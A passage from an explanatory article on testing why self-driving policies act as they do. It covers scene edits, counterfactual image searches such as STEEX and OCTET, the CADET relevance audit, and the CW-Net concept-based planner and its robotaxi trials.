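| Delete an object from the planner's list | Almost none | The policy uses images, or the object was never on the list |
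| Paint the object out of the images | A mask for every camera and frame, and manual checking | The painting leaves traces or misses a shadow |
| Generate new video | Computing time, and checking for unwanted changes | The generator alters other parts of the scene |
| Reconstruct the scene in 3D | Good recordings and time to build the model | The car moves to where the cameras never went |
| Build the scene in a simulator | Modelling the road and traffic | The policy reacts differently to simulated images |
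| Move real objects on a track | Staff, vehicles and track time | Light, weather and the car's path differ between runs |

Deleting an entry from an object list is the cleanest edit because it leaves no visual trace. *Attention Is Not Relevance* uses PlanT 2.0 partly for this reason. If the invented car's planner also takes an object list as input, the investigator can delete the neighbour in seconds.

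Painting an object out of real images takes much more work. Manalu and colleagues did it for three vision-language-action models (Alpamayo-R1, its successor Alpamayo-1.5 and AutoVLA), removing the object that each model had named as its reason for acting. Software located the object in the first frame where it was visible, outlined it and followed the outline through the later frames of every camera that saw it. People then corrected the outlines. For Alpamayo-1.5, removing 157 objects took 1,332 outlines, more than eight per object.

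They compared three tools for filling in the background. Five people rated sample results from 1 to 5.

| Question for the raters | DiffuEraser | RORem | ObjectClear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the edited scene look realistic? | 3.19 | 3.40 | 4.45 |
| Is the object gone and the background convincing? | 3.24 | 3.65 | 4.64 |
| Are its shadows, reflections and glare gone? | 3.21 | 3.44 | 4.67 |
| Is the rest of the picture unchanged? | 3.96 | 4.12 | 4.70 |

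ObjectClear was rated highest on every question, partly because it can also edit outside the outline to remove shadows and reflections. But it works on single images, so the background it generates may change from frame to frame. DiffuEraser is designed for video and should keep the background more consistent, but it received the lowest ratings.

Video generators can produce a new sequence instead of repairing an old one. Li, Li and colleagues mention GAIA-1, a model from the British company Wayve that generates driving video from text, actions and existing video. A video generated to show "the same street without the pothole" might also have slightly different traffic or lighting. Measuring how much the offset varies across several generated versions would show whether those differences matter.

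A 3D reconstruction is built from the recording, so it can preserve more of the original street. Software can remove an object from the reconstruction and render what the cameras would record from a new position. The images are most reliable near the recorded path. If the policy steers 2 m to one side, the software has to generate surfaces that no camera recorded, such as the far side of a parked van.

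In a simulator, an engineer can change one object exactly, switch off its shadow and let other drivers react. But a policy trained on real camera images may not respond to a simulated pothole as it would to a real one, so the first run should reproduce the original event without edits. If policy A swerves only 0.10 m in simulation but swerved 0.60 m on the road, removing simulated objects will reveal little about why it swerved on the road.

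On a test track, a team can drive past a real hole, cover it with a steel plate and drive past again. The cameras then receive unedited images. But the plate is itself a new object, a second driver has to hold the neighbouring car 0.3 m from the line every time, and 80 runs (20 for each of the four scenes) would take far longer than in software. A track test is therefore most useful for checking one or two important results, much as physically removing a traffic cone settled whether it was making a car stop.

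### Searching for the smallest change

All the edits so far test a cause that somebody already suspects. A counterfactual image search instead looks for the smallest change to a picture that would change the decision, and that change suggests what mattered.

The idea comes from work on automated decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a decision by describing a small change that would have led to a different one. They noted that, for images, the smallest change that flips a neural network's answer may be an adversarial perturbation, a faint pattern of pixel changes that means nothing to a person. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial perturbations are formally equivalent and differ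 in whether the change means something to people.

Early work on driving avoided this by removing whole objects. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a review, describes a method that removes objects from a scene to find which one's removal changes the decision from "Stop" to "Go". *SAFE* (2023) uses an attribution map to guide an image generator. In one example, the generator fades out the vehicle in front until the decision changes to "Go". *SAFE* treats such results as evidence that the network had learned to use relevant features. But a generator that edits where the map is bright will tend to miss influences that the map doesn't show.

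Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), in *STEEX*, looked for changes in the codes from which a generator draws the picture. One network first divides the image into 20 classes, such as road, car and building. Another compresses the appearance of each class c into a code z_c, and a generator G redraws the scene from the layout S and all the codes together. The search then adjusts the codes to minimise

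L_decision(M(G(S, z)), y) + λ Σ_c ‖z_c − z_c⁰‖²

M is the network under study, y is the opposite decision and z_c⁰ is the original code. The first term pushes the search towards the opposite decision, the second keeps the image close to the original, and λ sets the balance between them. Because the generator can produce only images that resemble its training images, the search is much less likely to flip the decision by adding invisible noise.

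STEEX studied a classifier that decides whether a car can move forward, so there was no trajectory. It changed the classifier's decision in over 99.5% of cases. Its changes to the scene often involved traffic lights and brake lights, which was reassuring. Less reassuringly, red or green gleams on the fronts of buildings could also flip the decision.

STEEX can also restrict the search to one class. In a scene with a red light and a stopped car ahead, the unrestricted search turned the light green and switched off the car's brake lights, which left it unclear whether both changes were necessary. A search limited to traffic lights showed that changing the light alone was enough to flip the decision, even with the stopped car still blocking the way. Jacob and colleagues note that such a result may reveal a safety problem.

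STEEX keeps the layout fixed, so it can repaint a car but can't move or remove it. OCTET, from the same research group at the car-parts supplier Valeo, lifts this restriction. Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, represent a picture as up to 40 "blobs". Each has five numbers for its position, size, shape and angle, written φ_k, and a code for its appearance, ψ_k. The distance from the original is

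Σ_k (‖φ_k − φ_k⁰‖₁ + ‖ψ_k − ψ_k⁰‖₁)

Adding up absolute differences in this way favours changing a few blobs and leaving the rest alone. The user can also restrict the search to positions, to appearance or to one object. In one scene, the classifier's output was not "stop", although the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on. Using OCTET, the researchers found that the output would have changed to "stop" if that car had been closer and its lights clearer, or if brake lights had appeared on another vehicle. They had not expected the second result.

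They tested whether such pictures help people. They trained a classifier to decide whether a car can turn right, with a deliberate flaw that let cars on the left influence the answer. Twenty people saw images, the classifier's decisions and OCTET's edited versions, and another 20 saw only the images and decisions. On new images, the first group predicted the classifier's answer correctly 70% of the time and the second group 52.5% (p = 0.0028); guessing would give about 50%. When asked what they had learned about the classifier, 13 of the 20 people in the first group and none in the second used the word "left", which the researchers counted as finding the flaw. The groups were small and the scoring was generous, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

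One reason may be that even the "smallest" change often alters several things at once. *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) lists the differences that a vision-language model found in one pair of images. Parked cars had appeared on both sides, but the buildings were also closer, the streetlights were easier to see, the sky was cloudier and the car's own dashboard was brighter. Any of these could have influenced the decision.

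The talk presents GIFT, a system that treats such differences as hypotheses. It collects descriptions of many image pairs, and a language model proposes general explanations from them, 13 in the example. GIFT then uses an image editor to add or remove each suspected feature in other pictures, and measures how often the decision changes. The slides give effects of 51%, 45% and 27% for three candidates. According to the slides, everyone who saw GIFT's explanations found the planted flaw, but the number of people isn't given. GIFT uses the search only to decide what to test, and does the testing with the kind of scene edit described at the start.

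Newer methods improve the image generator or the control over it:

- *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) directs the search towards features that are causally relevant to the correct label.
- *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) lets users switch named concepts on and off while it generates the picture.
- Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, a project with co-authors at the carmaker Stellantis, report realistic edits at a much lower computing cost than earlier generators.
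- *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* divides the image into object "slots" and edits them separately, somewhat like OCTET's blobs.

The amount of computation is a practical concern. *FiRe* (2026) notes that DiME, the first method to use diffusion models (which turn noise into an image step by step), usually has to clean up a noisy image repeatedly before the classifier can assess it. *FiRe* also notes that methods that edit only a fixed region may not adapt as the relevant evidence shifts.

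These are general methods for image classifiers, and some of their advantages could be drawbacks for investigating a swerve. A search that favours causally relevant features is less likely to reveal that a policy is reacting to a shadow. The concept-based method is designed to preserve correlations between features. If potholes and heavy traffic usually occur together, it might remove both, when the investigator needs to test them separately.

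To use this kind of search on the invented swerve, an engineer would have to replace "flip the decision" with a numerical goal, such as reducing the planned offset below 0.30 m. That seems feasible if the engineer can compute gradients through the policy, since Zemni and colleagues changed the same term to adapt OCTET to a network that marks the drivable area. For policy A, the search might only need to move the neighbouring car away from the line. For policy B, it would have to change both the car and the pothole, so it could reveal overdetermination even if no one had suspected it. The search might also never find the strip of tar if the generator can't draw one well.

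### Checking the edits themselves

Editing artefacts are the most obvious source of error. Manalu and colleagues excluded scenes in which the object was still visible, the background was badly distorted or some trace still identified the object, such as the red glare of a removed vehicle's taillights. But their ratings measure whether people find an edit convincing, and adversarial perturbations show that networks can react to things people don't notice. The placebo edit addresses this problem directly. Repeating the real edit with a second tool also helps, because two tools are unlikely to leave the same traces.

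Generators that redraw the whole picture may slightly change regions outside the target because they don't reproduce the original perfectly, as Jacob and colleagues acknowledge. As a further control, the investigator should therefore redraw the scene without any intended change and run the policy on that. If the offset falls from 0.60 m to 0.45 m, redrawing alone has caused 0.15 m of any later difference. OCTET reduces the problem by adjusting its reconstruction until the classifier's internal features are close to those for the original image.

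An edit can also change more than one thing at once. When the neighbouring car is removed, its shadow usually goes with it, and whatever was behind the car comes into view. The shadow should go too if the question is whether the policy would have swerved without the neighbour there. If the question is whether the policy reacted to the car or to its shadow, the investigator has to remove each separately. If policy A's offset stays near 0.60 m when only the car is removed and drops when only the shadow is removed, it was reacting to the shadow. These pictures are physically impossible, so each needs its own placebo. The investigator can test the effect of the newly visible background by replacing it with something neutral, such as a plain wall.

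If a policy receives several frames, the edit has to cover all of them. If the pothole is missing only from the last of four frames, the policy may still react to the pothole in the first three, or to its sudden disappearance. Manalu and colleagues avoided this by editing every frame in which the object was visible. They kept the car's recorded motion, as the procedure requires, but that motion can preserve an effect of the removed object. Suppose the invented car had already moved 0.10 m to the left because of the pothole. With the pothole painted out, the policy would still receive a history of drifting left and might continue the drift. To check for this, the investigator can start the edited run before the pothole became detectable and let the policy build up its own motion and memory. A large difference between the early and late starts means that part of the pothole's effect came through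 the recorded history.

An open-loop edit shows only how the next plan changes. With the neighbour removed, Policy A plans to move 0.12 m, but it will keep replanning and could still swerve when the pothole is closer. Other drivers may also react to the new path. Running the policy in closed loop through the edited scene, with other vehicles that can respond, shows whether the final path changes as much as the first plan did.

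In a closed-loop run, once the car in the edited scene takes a slightly different line, its camera views, speed and surrounding traffic also diverge from the original drive, so a difference three seconds later may have little to do with the pothole. The policy's first plan after the edit is therefore better evidence of what triggered the swerve, though the completed drive better shows whether the car would have missed the hole.

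## Telling a relevant influence from an incidental cue

The removal tests showed that the neighbouring car accounts for 0.48 m of policy A's swerve, but not that the car was a good reason to swerve. If a billboard had moved policy A by 0.48 m, removing the billboard would have given the same result. An engineer would probably want to keep the response to a close car and get rid of any response to a billboard.

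*Who Make Drivers Stop?* (2020) identifies risks by removal alone. Given a video of a car that stops, its algorithm removes each object in turn and reports as the risk the one whose removal gives the highest "Go" score from a driving model. If the model had learned to stop for mailboxes, the algorithm would report a mailbox. To recognise that as a mistake, we need a standard of relevance that doesn't come from the model.

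### Asking people what matters

People can provide that standard. For *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people look at each 20-second segment of a set of Waymo recordings and mark every road user who would influence a human driver. A road user counted as relevant if any of the five marked it. On average, 13% of road users counted as relevant. All five people agreed on most of these, but 24% were marked by only one person. *Causal Agents* calls causality "an inherently subjective label".

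The researchers then deleted the irrelevant road users from the input of several models that predict the recorded car's path. The models' error changed by 25% to 38% on average, and sometimes it fell. This may be partly because deleting them all leaves an unusually empty road. When the researchers deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the error changed by 0.051 m, compared with 0.145 m when they deleted the relevant ones. The models therefore responded more to the road users people considered relevant, but the others also affected their predictions.

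*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts objects into three categories instead of two. An object is active if removing it from the previous two seconds would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is dormant if it has no such effect yet but could have one within half a second by taking a single action, like a pedestrian at the kerb who might walk out. Anything else in view is a distractor. A language model drafted the labels for 3,189 scenes, and people checked them all. They corrected 46% of the drafts, so this kind of labelling still takes a lot of human work.

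### How CADET scores an object

*CADET* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) audits a finished planner without retraining it, and replaces the human labels with a formula based on geometry and motion. Its developers argue that driving data alone can't provide the standard for telling relevant influences from incidental cues. If a mailbox accompanied braking in sun, rain and darkness alike, the planner would rely on it strongly and consistently, just as it would on a real cause.

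CADET first measures reliance, which is how far the planned trajectory moves when one object is removed:

rᵢ = ‖f(Q, e) − f(Q without i, e)‖

f is the planner, Q is its list of internal descriptions of detected objects, and e is the car's own state. CADET removes an object by setting its description to zero and rerunning the planning stage, without editing the image. It then divides each rᵢ by the largest in the scene to get a relative reliance Ĩᵢ between 0 and 1.

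Next, it estimates whether the object could physically affect the car's decision:

ρᵢ = cᵢ · max(πᵢ, τᵢ) · ωᵢ

Here cᵢ is the detector's confidence that the object is there. Path overlap, πᵢ, measures how far the object, or its predicted movement, extends into the corridor the car will drive through. Urgency, τᵢ, is 1 − TTC/T_max, limited to values between 0 and 1, where TTC is the time to collision and T_max is a fixed maximum. Urgency is zero for anything that isn't on course to hit the car. The class weight, ωᵢ, is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians.

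The combined score is high when the planner relies on an object that has little physical relevance:

PCRᵢ = Ĩᵢ · (1 − ρᵢ) · (1 + λσᵢ)

σᵢ measures how much the reliance varies between conditions such as day and night, and λ sets its weight. An audit of a single moment has no σᵢ, so the last factor drops out. There is also a hard gate, which sets the score to zero if ρᵢ is 0.6 or more. CADET flags every object that scores above 0.5.

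The table applies this to an invented policy that relies on both the neighbouring car and a trailer parked on the verge. The lane is 3.5 m wide, and the corridor extends 2 m to each side of the car's centre line, as in Guo and colleagues' audit. T_max is 10 seconds and both class weights are 1. For simplicity, reliance is the change in sideways offset after 2 seconds.

| | Trailer on the verge | Neighbour drifting towards the line | Neighbour on a steady course |
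|---|---|---|---|
| Change in offset when removed | 0.21 m | 0.35 m | 0.35 m |
| Relative reliance Ĩ | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Detection confidence c | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Path overlap π | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Time to collision | None | 5 s | None |
| Urgency τ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Plausibility ρ | 0 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0 |
| Combined score | 0.6 | 0 (gate) | 1 |
| Flagged? | Yes | No | Yes |

CADET flags the trailer, as it should, and accepts the drifting neighbour, but it also flags the neighbour that keeps a steady course. That car's nearest side is 1.75 + 0.3 = 2.05 m from the middle of the lane, so it is 5 cm outside the corridor. Many careful drivers would still give it more room.

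The example also shows that the gate has little effect here, because when ρ is at least 0.6, Ĩ(1 − ρ) is at most 0.4, which is already below the threshold for flagging. The gate matters mainly when σ is available and raises the score.

Dividing by the largest reliance also has a drawback, because one object in every scene gets Ĩ = 1 even if removing it moves the plan by only a millimetre. An investigator should therefore check the reliance in metres before taking a flag seriously.

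### Results on invented and real scenes

Real recordings don't come with a list of the objects a planner wrongly relies on, so Guo and colleagues built SpurGen, a set of 400 simple synthetic scenes. A mock planner brakes for vehicles and pedestrians in its way, but it is also deliberately built to brake wrongly for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards in sunshine. The scenes contain about 1,790 objects, and the planner wrongly relies on about 265 of them.

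In the table, precision is the share of flagged objects that were real cases of wrong reliance, and recall is the share of all such cases that the method flagged. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag whatever moves the plan most | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Flag whatever is physically implausible | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Flag whatever has an effect that varies with conditions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
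| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Reliance alone finds most of the mailboxes but also flags vehicles that the planner should brake for. Plausibility alone flags hundreds of trees that the planner ignores. Combining the two avoids both errors. F1 stays at 0.90 even with heavy noise in the object data, but falls to 0.61 with a mock planner that relies only weakly on the wrong objects. The test also favours CADET, because nearly all the wrongly used objects in SpurGen are off the road and all the real hazards are in the car's way or approaching it. The benchmark therefore shows that the formula works when an object's position and motion determine whether it is relevant.

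The researchers also audited SparseDrive, a publicly available planner, on 81 moments from nuScenes. Removing a physically relevant object (ρ of at least 0.6) changed the plan by 4.6% on average, while removing an irrelevant one (ρ below 0.2) changed it by 0.5%. The ratio is about 9.5, so SparseDrive responded mostly to objects that could affect it.

The exception was the most influential irrelevant object in each frame, which moved the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as a typical relevant object. Guo and colleagues describe this reliance on irrelevant objects as occasionally severe. But they compare the most influential of roughly 40 irrelevant objects in a frame with the average relevant one, and the largest of 40 small effects can be sizeable by chance. Comparing the most influential object of each kind in the same frame would be fairer. There were also few relevant objects to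 average over; one part of the analysis counted only 64 in the whole set.

CADET can also mask the objects it flags and let the planner plan again. When this was done on SparseDrive, the average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.89 m to 0.96 m, and the collision rate rose from 0.00% to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues describe the distance as unchanged, although it rose by 8%. They conclude that standard open-loop scores can't show whether a planner relies on the wrong things. That fits the earlier findings about such scores, but a change of 0.07 m doesn't show that the masked planner drives better. They leave closed-loop tests to future work.

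### A stability test that always gives a perfect score

Guo and colleagues use a stability index to measure whether masking helps. They alter objects that shouldn't matter, measure how far the plan moves, and subtract the average movement from 1, so a plan that never moves scores 1.

It is difficult to choose which objects shouldn't matter. Suppose the test alters the objects with a plausibility near zero, and the method under test has already masked those same objects. The planner receives none of the altered objects, so its plan can't change and the index is exactly 1.00. It would be 1.00 even if the plausibility formula were badly wrong and the mask had hidden a child at the kerb. Guo and colleagues call this result degenerate and don't accept it as evidence.

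An alternative for SpurGen is to insert new objects that are irrelevant by design. On this test, masking with CADET raised the mock planner's stability from 0.82 to 0.97. Masking everything implausible raised it slightly more, to 0.99, but hid 67% of all objects, while CADET hid 13%. A high stability score therefore doesn't show that a method has found the objects the planner relied on. CADET flagged 80% of the inserted objects and missed those with a relative reliance below the 0.5 threshold.

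The insertion test isn't available for the nuScenes recordings, so the researchers chose objects there by plausibility score and describe the result as an upper bound. Masking raised SparseDrive's index from 0.887 to 0.896, so even the upper bound shows only a slight gain in stability.

### Relevant things that are not in the way

Drivers respond to many things they aren't going to hit. Suppose a ball rolls out from behind a parked car, crosses the lane and stops on the far side. It no longer overlaps the path and has no time to collision, so its plausibility is zero. But a child may be running after it, so the policy is right to keep braking. CADET would still flag the ball if the policy relied on it heavily.

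A ball is an indicator of a hazard, and CADET's formula has no term for indicators. The class weight doesn't help, because it multiplies the larger of overlap and urgency. Both can be zero for a pedestrian standing at the kerb, and then the product is zero whatever the weight. Chembu and colleagues' dormant category includes this pedestrian, but not a child hidden behind a parked car, because their labels cover only objects in view.

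Influence can also be indirect. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) describes an elderly pedestrian who never comes near the robot but makes another pedestrian change course, who in turn affects the robot's path. On a road, a car four places ahead can have the same kind of indirect effect when it brakes. Roelofs and colleagues didn't expect their labellers to trace such chains, and in a queue like this they expected a label only for the car directly in front. Human labels can therefore leave out indirect causes as well.

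Parked cars can also be useful evidence of where the road goes. In some of Roelofs and colleagues' examples, deleting the irrelevant vehicles led the models to predict paths that broke traffic rules. The researchers suspect that the models had been using other vehicles to infer the road's layout. Relying on vehicles in this way is a weakness in a model with a detailed map, as these had, but it is sensible for a camera-only policy on a road without markings.

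To tell an indicator from an incidental cue, an engineer has to ask why the cue accompanies the hazard and whether it would still do so in another city. Brake lights would still accompany slowing traffic there, unlike a billboard that happened to stand before a busy junction. The engineer can then edit a scene to check whether the policy's response depends on the link between cue and hazard. If the policy brakes for a ball near the road, the edit could put the ball behind a continuous fence, where no child could follow it into the road. A policy that still brakes just as hard is probably reacting to the sight of the ball. Because the fence could also affect braking, the test needs a version with the fence but no ball.

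CADET's plausibility estimate covers only what the detector reports, and the SparseDrive audit covered only detected agents. If the detector has no category for potholes, the pothole in the invented swerve has no entry to remove, and CADET can't identify it as either a relevant cause or an incidental one. The same is true of tree shadows, damp asphalt and building facades, the last of which Guo and colleagues use as an example of a misleading cue. A policy that takes in camera images may therefore rely on an incidental cue even if the audit flags nothing.

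Uncertain detections cause a more dangerous error. Suppose a pedestrian is in the middle of the lane at night, and the detector's confidence is 0.4. With full path overlap and a class weight of 1, the plausibility is also 0.4. If this pedestrian has the largest influence on the plan, the combined score is 1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.6, so CADET flags the pedestrian and masking hides them from the planner. The gate prevents masking from removing a true cause, as the paper claims, only when the plausibility estimate is right.

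The corridor width, class weights and thresholds are human judgements, like the labels in *Causal Agents*, but they have the advantage that the engineer must choose them before the audit and apply them equally to every object. An investigator can reasonably treat CADET's flags as a list of objects to examine, and rerun the audit with, for example, a corridor 0.2 m wider. The neighbour on a steady course would then overlap the corridor slightly, though perhaps not enough to avoid a flag.

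### Varying the cause by degrees

A policy can also react to a relevant object in the wrong way. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) found an example in the planner PlanT 2.0, which steers round roadworks in the CARLA simulator. When they moved the roadworks to the opposite lane or the roadside, the planner still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. When they left the warning sign in the lane but removed the cones behind it, the planner did not try to avoid the sign.

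In the original scene, the roadworks were in the car's way. A removal test would have shown that they caused the swerve, and a plausibility score would have rated them as a plausible cause. Only moving them showed that the planner had learned a fixed reaction to cones. The paper illustrates this with individual scenes and gives no counts. The planner was otherwise strong, with a driving score of 92.4 on the Bench2Drive benchmark.

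Gerstenecker and colleagues also varied the distance to the roadworks. At a moderate distance, the planned path was correct. When they placed the car closer, it needed to change lanes more sharply, but the planner produced nearly the same gradual path and would have hit the obstacle. They trace this to the training data, in which a rule-based driver always changed lanes in the same way.

The same kind of test works for the invented swerve. The investigator leaves the pothole in place and changes the gap between the neighbouring car and the lane line, again running each version 20 times. Policy C, also invented, gives the same results as policy A when the neighbouring car is 0.3 m from the lane line and when it is removed.

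| Gap between neighbour and lane line | Policy A moves left by | Policy C moves left by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |
| 0.8 m | 0.35 m | 0.58 m |
| 1.5 m | 0.14 m | 0.59 m |
| Neighbour removed | 0.12 m | 0.12 m |

Policy A moves less as the gap widens, and at 1.5 m it behaves almost as if the neighbour were gone, as we would expect if it keeps clear of nearby vehicles. Policy C moves about 0.6 m wherever the neighbour is, and the differences of 0.01 to 0.02 m could be due to chance. It seems to react to the mere presence of a car in the next lane.

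Policy A keeps more than a minimum distance from the neighbour when the road allows it. If it aimed for one fixed distance, widening the gap by 0.5 m would reduce its movement by the same amount, from 0.60 m to about 0.10 m, but it still moves 0.35 m.

Three gaps are enough to distinguish these two policies, but not to show how they respond at every distance. Policy C might stop reacting at 2 m, for instance. A response can also be flat because the policy has reached the edge of its lane and can't move further. That doesn't account for policy C's response, because the policy doesn't need to move 0.59 m for a car that is 1.5 m from the line.

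Moving the neighbouring car also changes where it appears in the image and how much road is visible beside it, so policy A could be responding to one of those instead of the gap. Varying something that shouldn't matter, such as the car's colour, also helps. If policy A moves 0.60 m for a white car and 0.30 m for a black one in the same position, it is responding to more than the gap.

### Potholes, shadows, patches and plates

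The investigator can vary both the pothole's depth and how much it looks like a hole. Darkness is an obvious feature for a policy to learn. *Rethinking Road Surface 3D Reconstruction and Pothole Detection* (2020) explains that potholes usually look darker than the surrounding road because of the shadows in them, and that their texture is coarser. According to *iWatchRoad* (2025), detectors trained without enough pictures of undamaged road tend to misclassify shadows and utility covers as potholes because they are dark.

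In this invented test, the neighbouring car is gone and each item lies in the path of the right wheels. Both policies move the car 0.57 m for the original pothole.

| Item in the wheel's path | Policy that reacts to holes | Policy that reacts to dark shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Dark pothole, 8 cm deep | 0.57 m | 0.57 m |
| Equally dark pothole, 2 cm deep | 0.21 m | 0.56 m |
| Shadow with the same outline | 0.05 m | 0.55 m |
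| Dark repair patch, level with the road | 0.06 m | 0.52 m |
| Grey steel plate over the hole | 0.10 m | 0.25 m |
| Deep pothole full of water that reflects the sky | 0.41 m | 0.06 m |

The shadow and the patch show which policy swerves unnecessarily. The water-filled pothole matters more for safety, because the policy that reacts to dark shapes drives into it. An investigator who tested only harmless look-alikes would find the unnecessary swerves but miss this failure.

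Moving for a look-alike is sometimes justified. A steel plate has raised edges and can be slippery, so moving 0.10 m to avoid part of it is reasonable. Repair patches are hard to judge. The detector in *Crack-pot* (2018) handled shadows well but often mistook patches for damage, and the paper notes that people also struggle to tell them apart without depth information.

Darkness can be an indicator or an incidental cue, depending on what causes it. A hole's depth darkens it, so a dark shape with a broken rim is good evidence of a hole, whereas a tree's shadow is not. The investigator should also check what information the policy had. If its lidar showed the surface was flat, swerving for a dark patch means the policy gave too much weight to colour. If it had only one blurred camera image, a small move to the left may have been a sensible precaution.

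## Reading concepts inside the policy

A policy that reacts to holes and one that reacts to dark shapes must compute different numbers somewhere between the image and the trajectory. Scene edits reveal that difference only through its effect on the driving. Researchers can also look for it inside the network, by finding internal quantities that match concepts, which are things people have words for, such as "pothole" or "vehicle close by".

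One approach is to build a network, called a concept bottleneck model, whose decision must pass through a list of named concepts. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) survey these models in *What’s in the Bottle*. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities* gives the example of a network that labels a picture "cherry" because it predicted the concepts "red fruit" and "circular fruit". The Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, applies the idea to a real car. Kenny and colleagues, of MIT and Motional, described it in a 2024 preprint and published the final version in *Nature* on 2 September 2026.

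### How CW-Net chooses a trajectory

CW-Net is a modified version of an existing Motional planner, which works in four steps:

1. It collects 146 candidate trajectories. A fixed procedure produces 143 smooth paths to points along the route, and a network that predicts road users' movements adds 3 more.
2. That same network summarises the scene as a list of numbers, h.
3. Another network combines h with each candidate i to give a joint description, zᵢ.
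4. A reward layer gives each zᵢ a score, and the car follows the candidate with the highest score.

CW-Net keeps the first three steps and replaces the reward layer with two small networks. A concept classifier, C, turns each joint description into a short list of concept values, and a new reward layer, R′, computes the score from those values:

cᵢ = C(zᵢ), rᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

The car follows the candidate with the highest rᵢ, and a display shows the concept values to the people in the car.

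The team froze the weights used in the first three steps and trained only C and R′, by minimising

L_total = ½ (L_concept + L_trajectory)

The first term falls as the concept values get closer to the recordings' labels. The second falls as CW-Net more often picks the trajectory that the original planner picked. CW-Net therefore learns to imitate the original planner rather than the human driver, including the planner's mistakes.

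The preprint used two sets of labels. One had eight: left, right, straight, slow, stopped, at an intersection, approaching a stopped vehicle, and within 3 m of another vehicle. The other had ten: slow, stopped, fast, following another vehicle, at an intersection, in a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone, and close to a stop sign, a traffic light, a pedestrian or a cyclist. Pairing each recorded moment with its candidate trajectories gave between 70.5 million and 423 million training examples. MIT News reports 130 million for the published version.

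### How well it drives and names what it sees

The preprint reports tests of the planners on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving. When following a lane or slowing from high speed, the original planner covered over 93% of the distance the human drivers did and avoided collisions more than 90% of the time. When starting from a stop, it covered only 74% of the distance and avoided collisions in 81% of runs. On average, CW-Net's distance from the human path differed from the original planner's by less than 0.01. Tomov reports a difference of under 1% in driving capability in a comparison with leading planning algorithms.

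The concept layer therefore seems to reduce driving quality only slightly. But two planners that differ little on average can still choose differently in a few scenes, and the concepts explain only CW-Net's choices. If the original planner had made the swerve in the invented example, an investigator would first have to run CW-Net on the same input and check that it swerves too.

The concept classifier performed much worse. The preprint gives an average accuracy of 54%, precision of 23% and recall of 77% on recordings held back from training. The classifier detected most of the moments when a concept applied, but for a typical concept, most of its positive predictions were wrong. The F1 score was 0.82 for "slow" and nearly zero for "close to a cyclist". The final figures may differ from the preprint's, but The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports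 that the validation results published with the *Nature* paper also show errors in concept classification.

Kenny and colleagues argue in the preprint that such errors can be useful. If the planner's internal descriptions don't separate red lights from green ones, the classifier will fail to tell them apart, which points to why the car ran the light. This reasoning works if the information is missing from the planner. But a classifier can also fail because it had too few training examples or is too simple to extract information the planner has. An engineer who sees a poor score has to find out which is true before changing the planner.

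### Three unexpected stops

The team installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi with a safety driver, who met three kinds of puzzling stop.

In the first case, the car stopped near a passenger pick-up zone, but its stops correlated with the parked cars rather than the zone. The preprint describes a general tendency that may be related. The classifier was strongly biased towards the concepts for being stopped and for being close to another vehicle, as if the planner often wrongly matched its surroundings to recordings in which it had been near other vehicles and had to stop. The researchers thought this probably also explained why the car tended to drive slowly, but said that confirming it would require lengthy validation.

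The second was the stop at a traffic cone, which recurred after the researchers removed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle" as active, although there was no such vehicle. This gave the researchers a new possible cause that nobody would have found by looking at the road.

It did not explain why the concept was active. Tomov says the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its past training data. The preprint notes that the same concept had higher values on a large open test track than in a car park, and attributes this to problems with the trajectory generator. That remark is about the whole track, so it may not apply to the cone. The two explanations imply different repairs, because new recordings might correct a false association in the network but wouldn't change a generator that works by a fixed procedure.

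The third was the stop for a cyclist, where the rule-based backup braked instead of the learned planner. The car stopped every time, so the safety driver assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the cyclist concept stayed below 1%, and the driver became more cautious before anyone had established the cause. The Rundown adds that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist.

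The car's logs would also have revealed which component was braking, but the display raised the suspicion while the driver could still act on it. The low value was weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the preprint's classifier had an F1 score near zero and would probably have shown a low value near any cyclist. The low value was correct for this planner, which had no cyclist data. With another planner, the value could stay low because the classifier had learned the concept badly, even if the planner was giving the cyclist plenty of room.

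### Whether the display helped people

For the preprint, 120 people watched videos of the three events online. One group saw CW-Net's explanations, and the other read only that the car had learned to drive from human experts. Both groups rated their agreement with the driver's original, mistaken explanation from 1 to 7. The average was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them.

That is a large difference, but the control group learned nothing about the event, so almost any specific information might have made people doubt the first explanation. The researchers also chose not to ask about the correct explanation, because CW-Net's output nearly revealed it. The result therefore shows that people gave up a wrong belief, but not what they believed instead.

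According to The Rundown, one published study involved nine experts from Motional and 30 other people. Another analysed answers from 99 participants and compared the concepts with information about the car's speed and steering, which is a fairer control because speed and steering also help people predict what a car will do. The researchers reported that the concepts improved predictions, including in surprising events.

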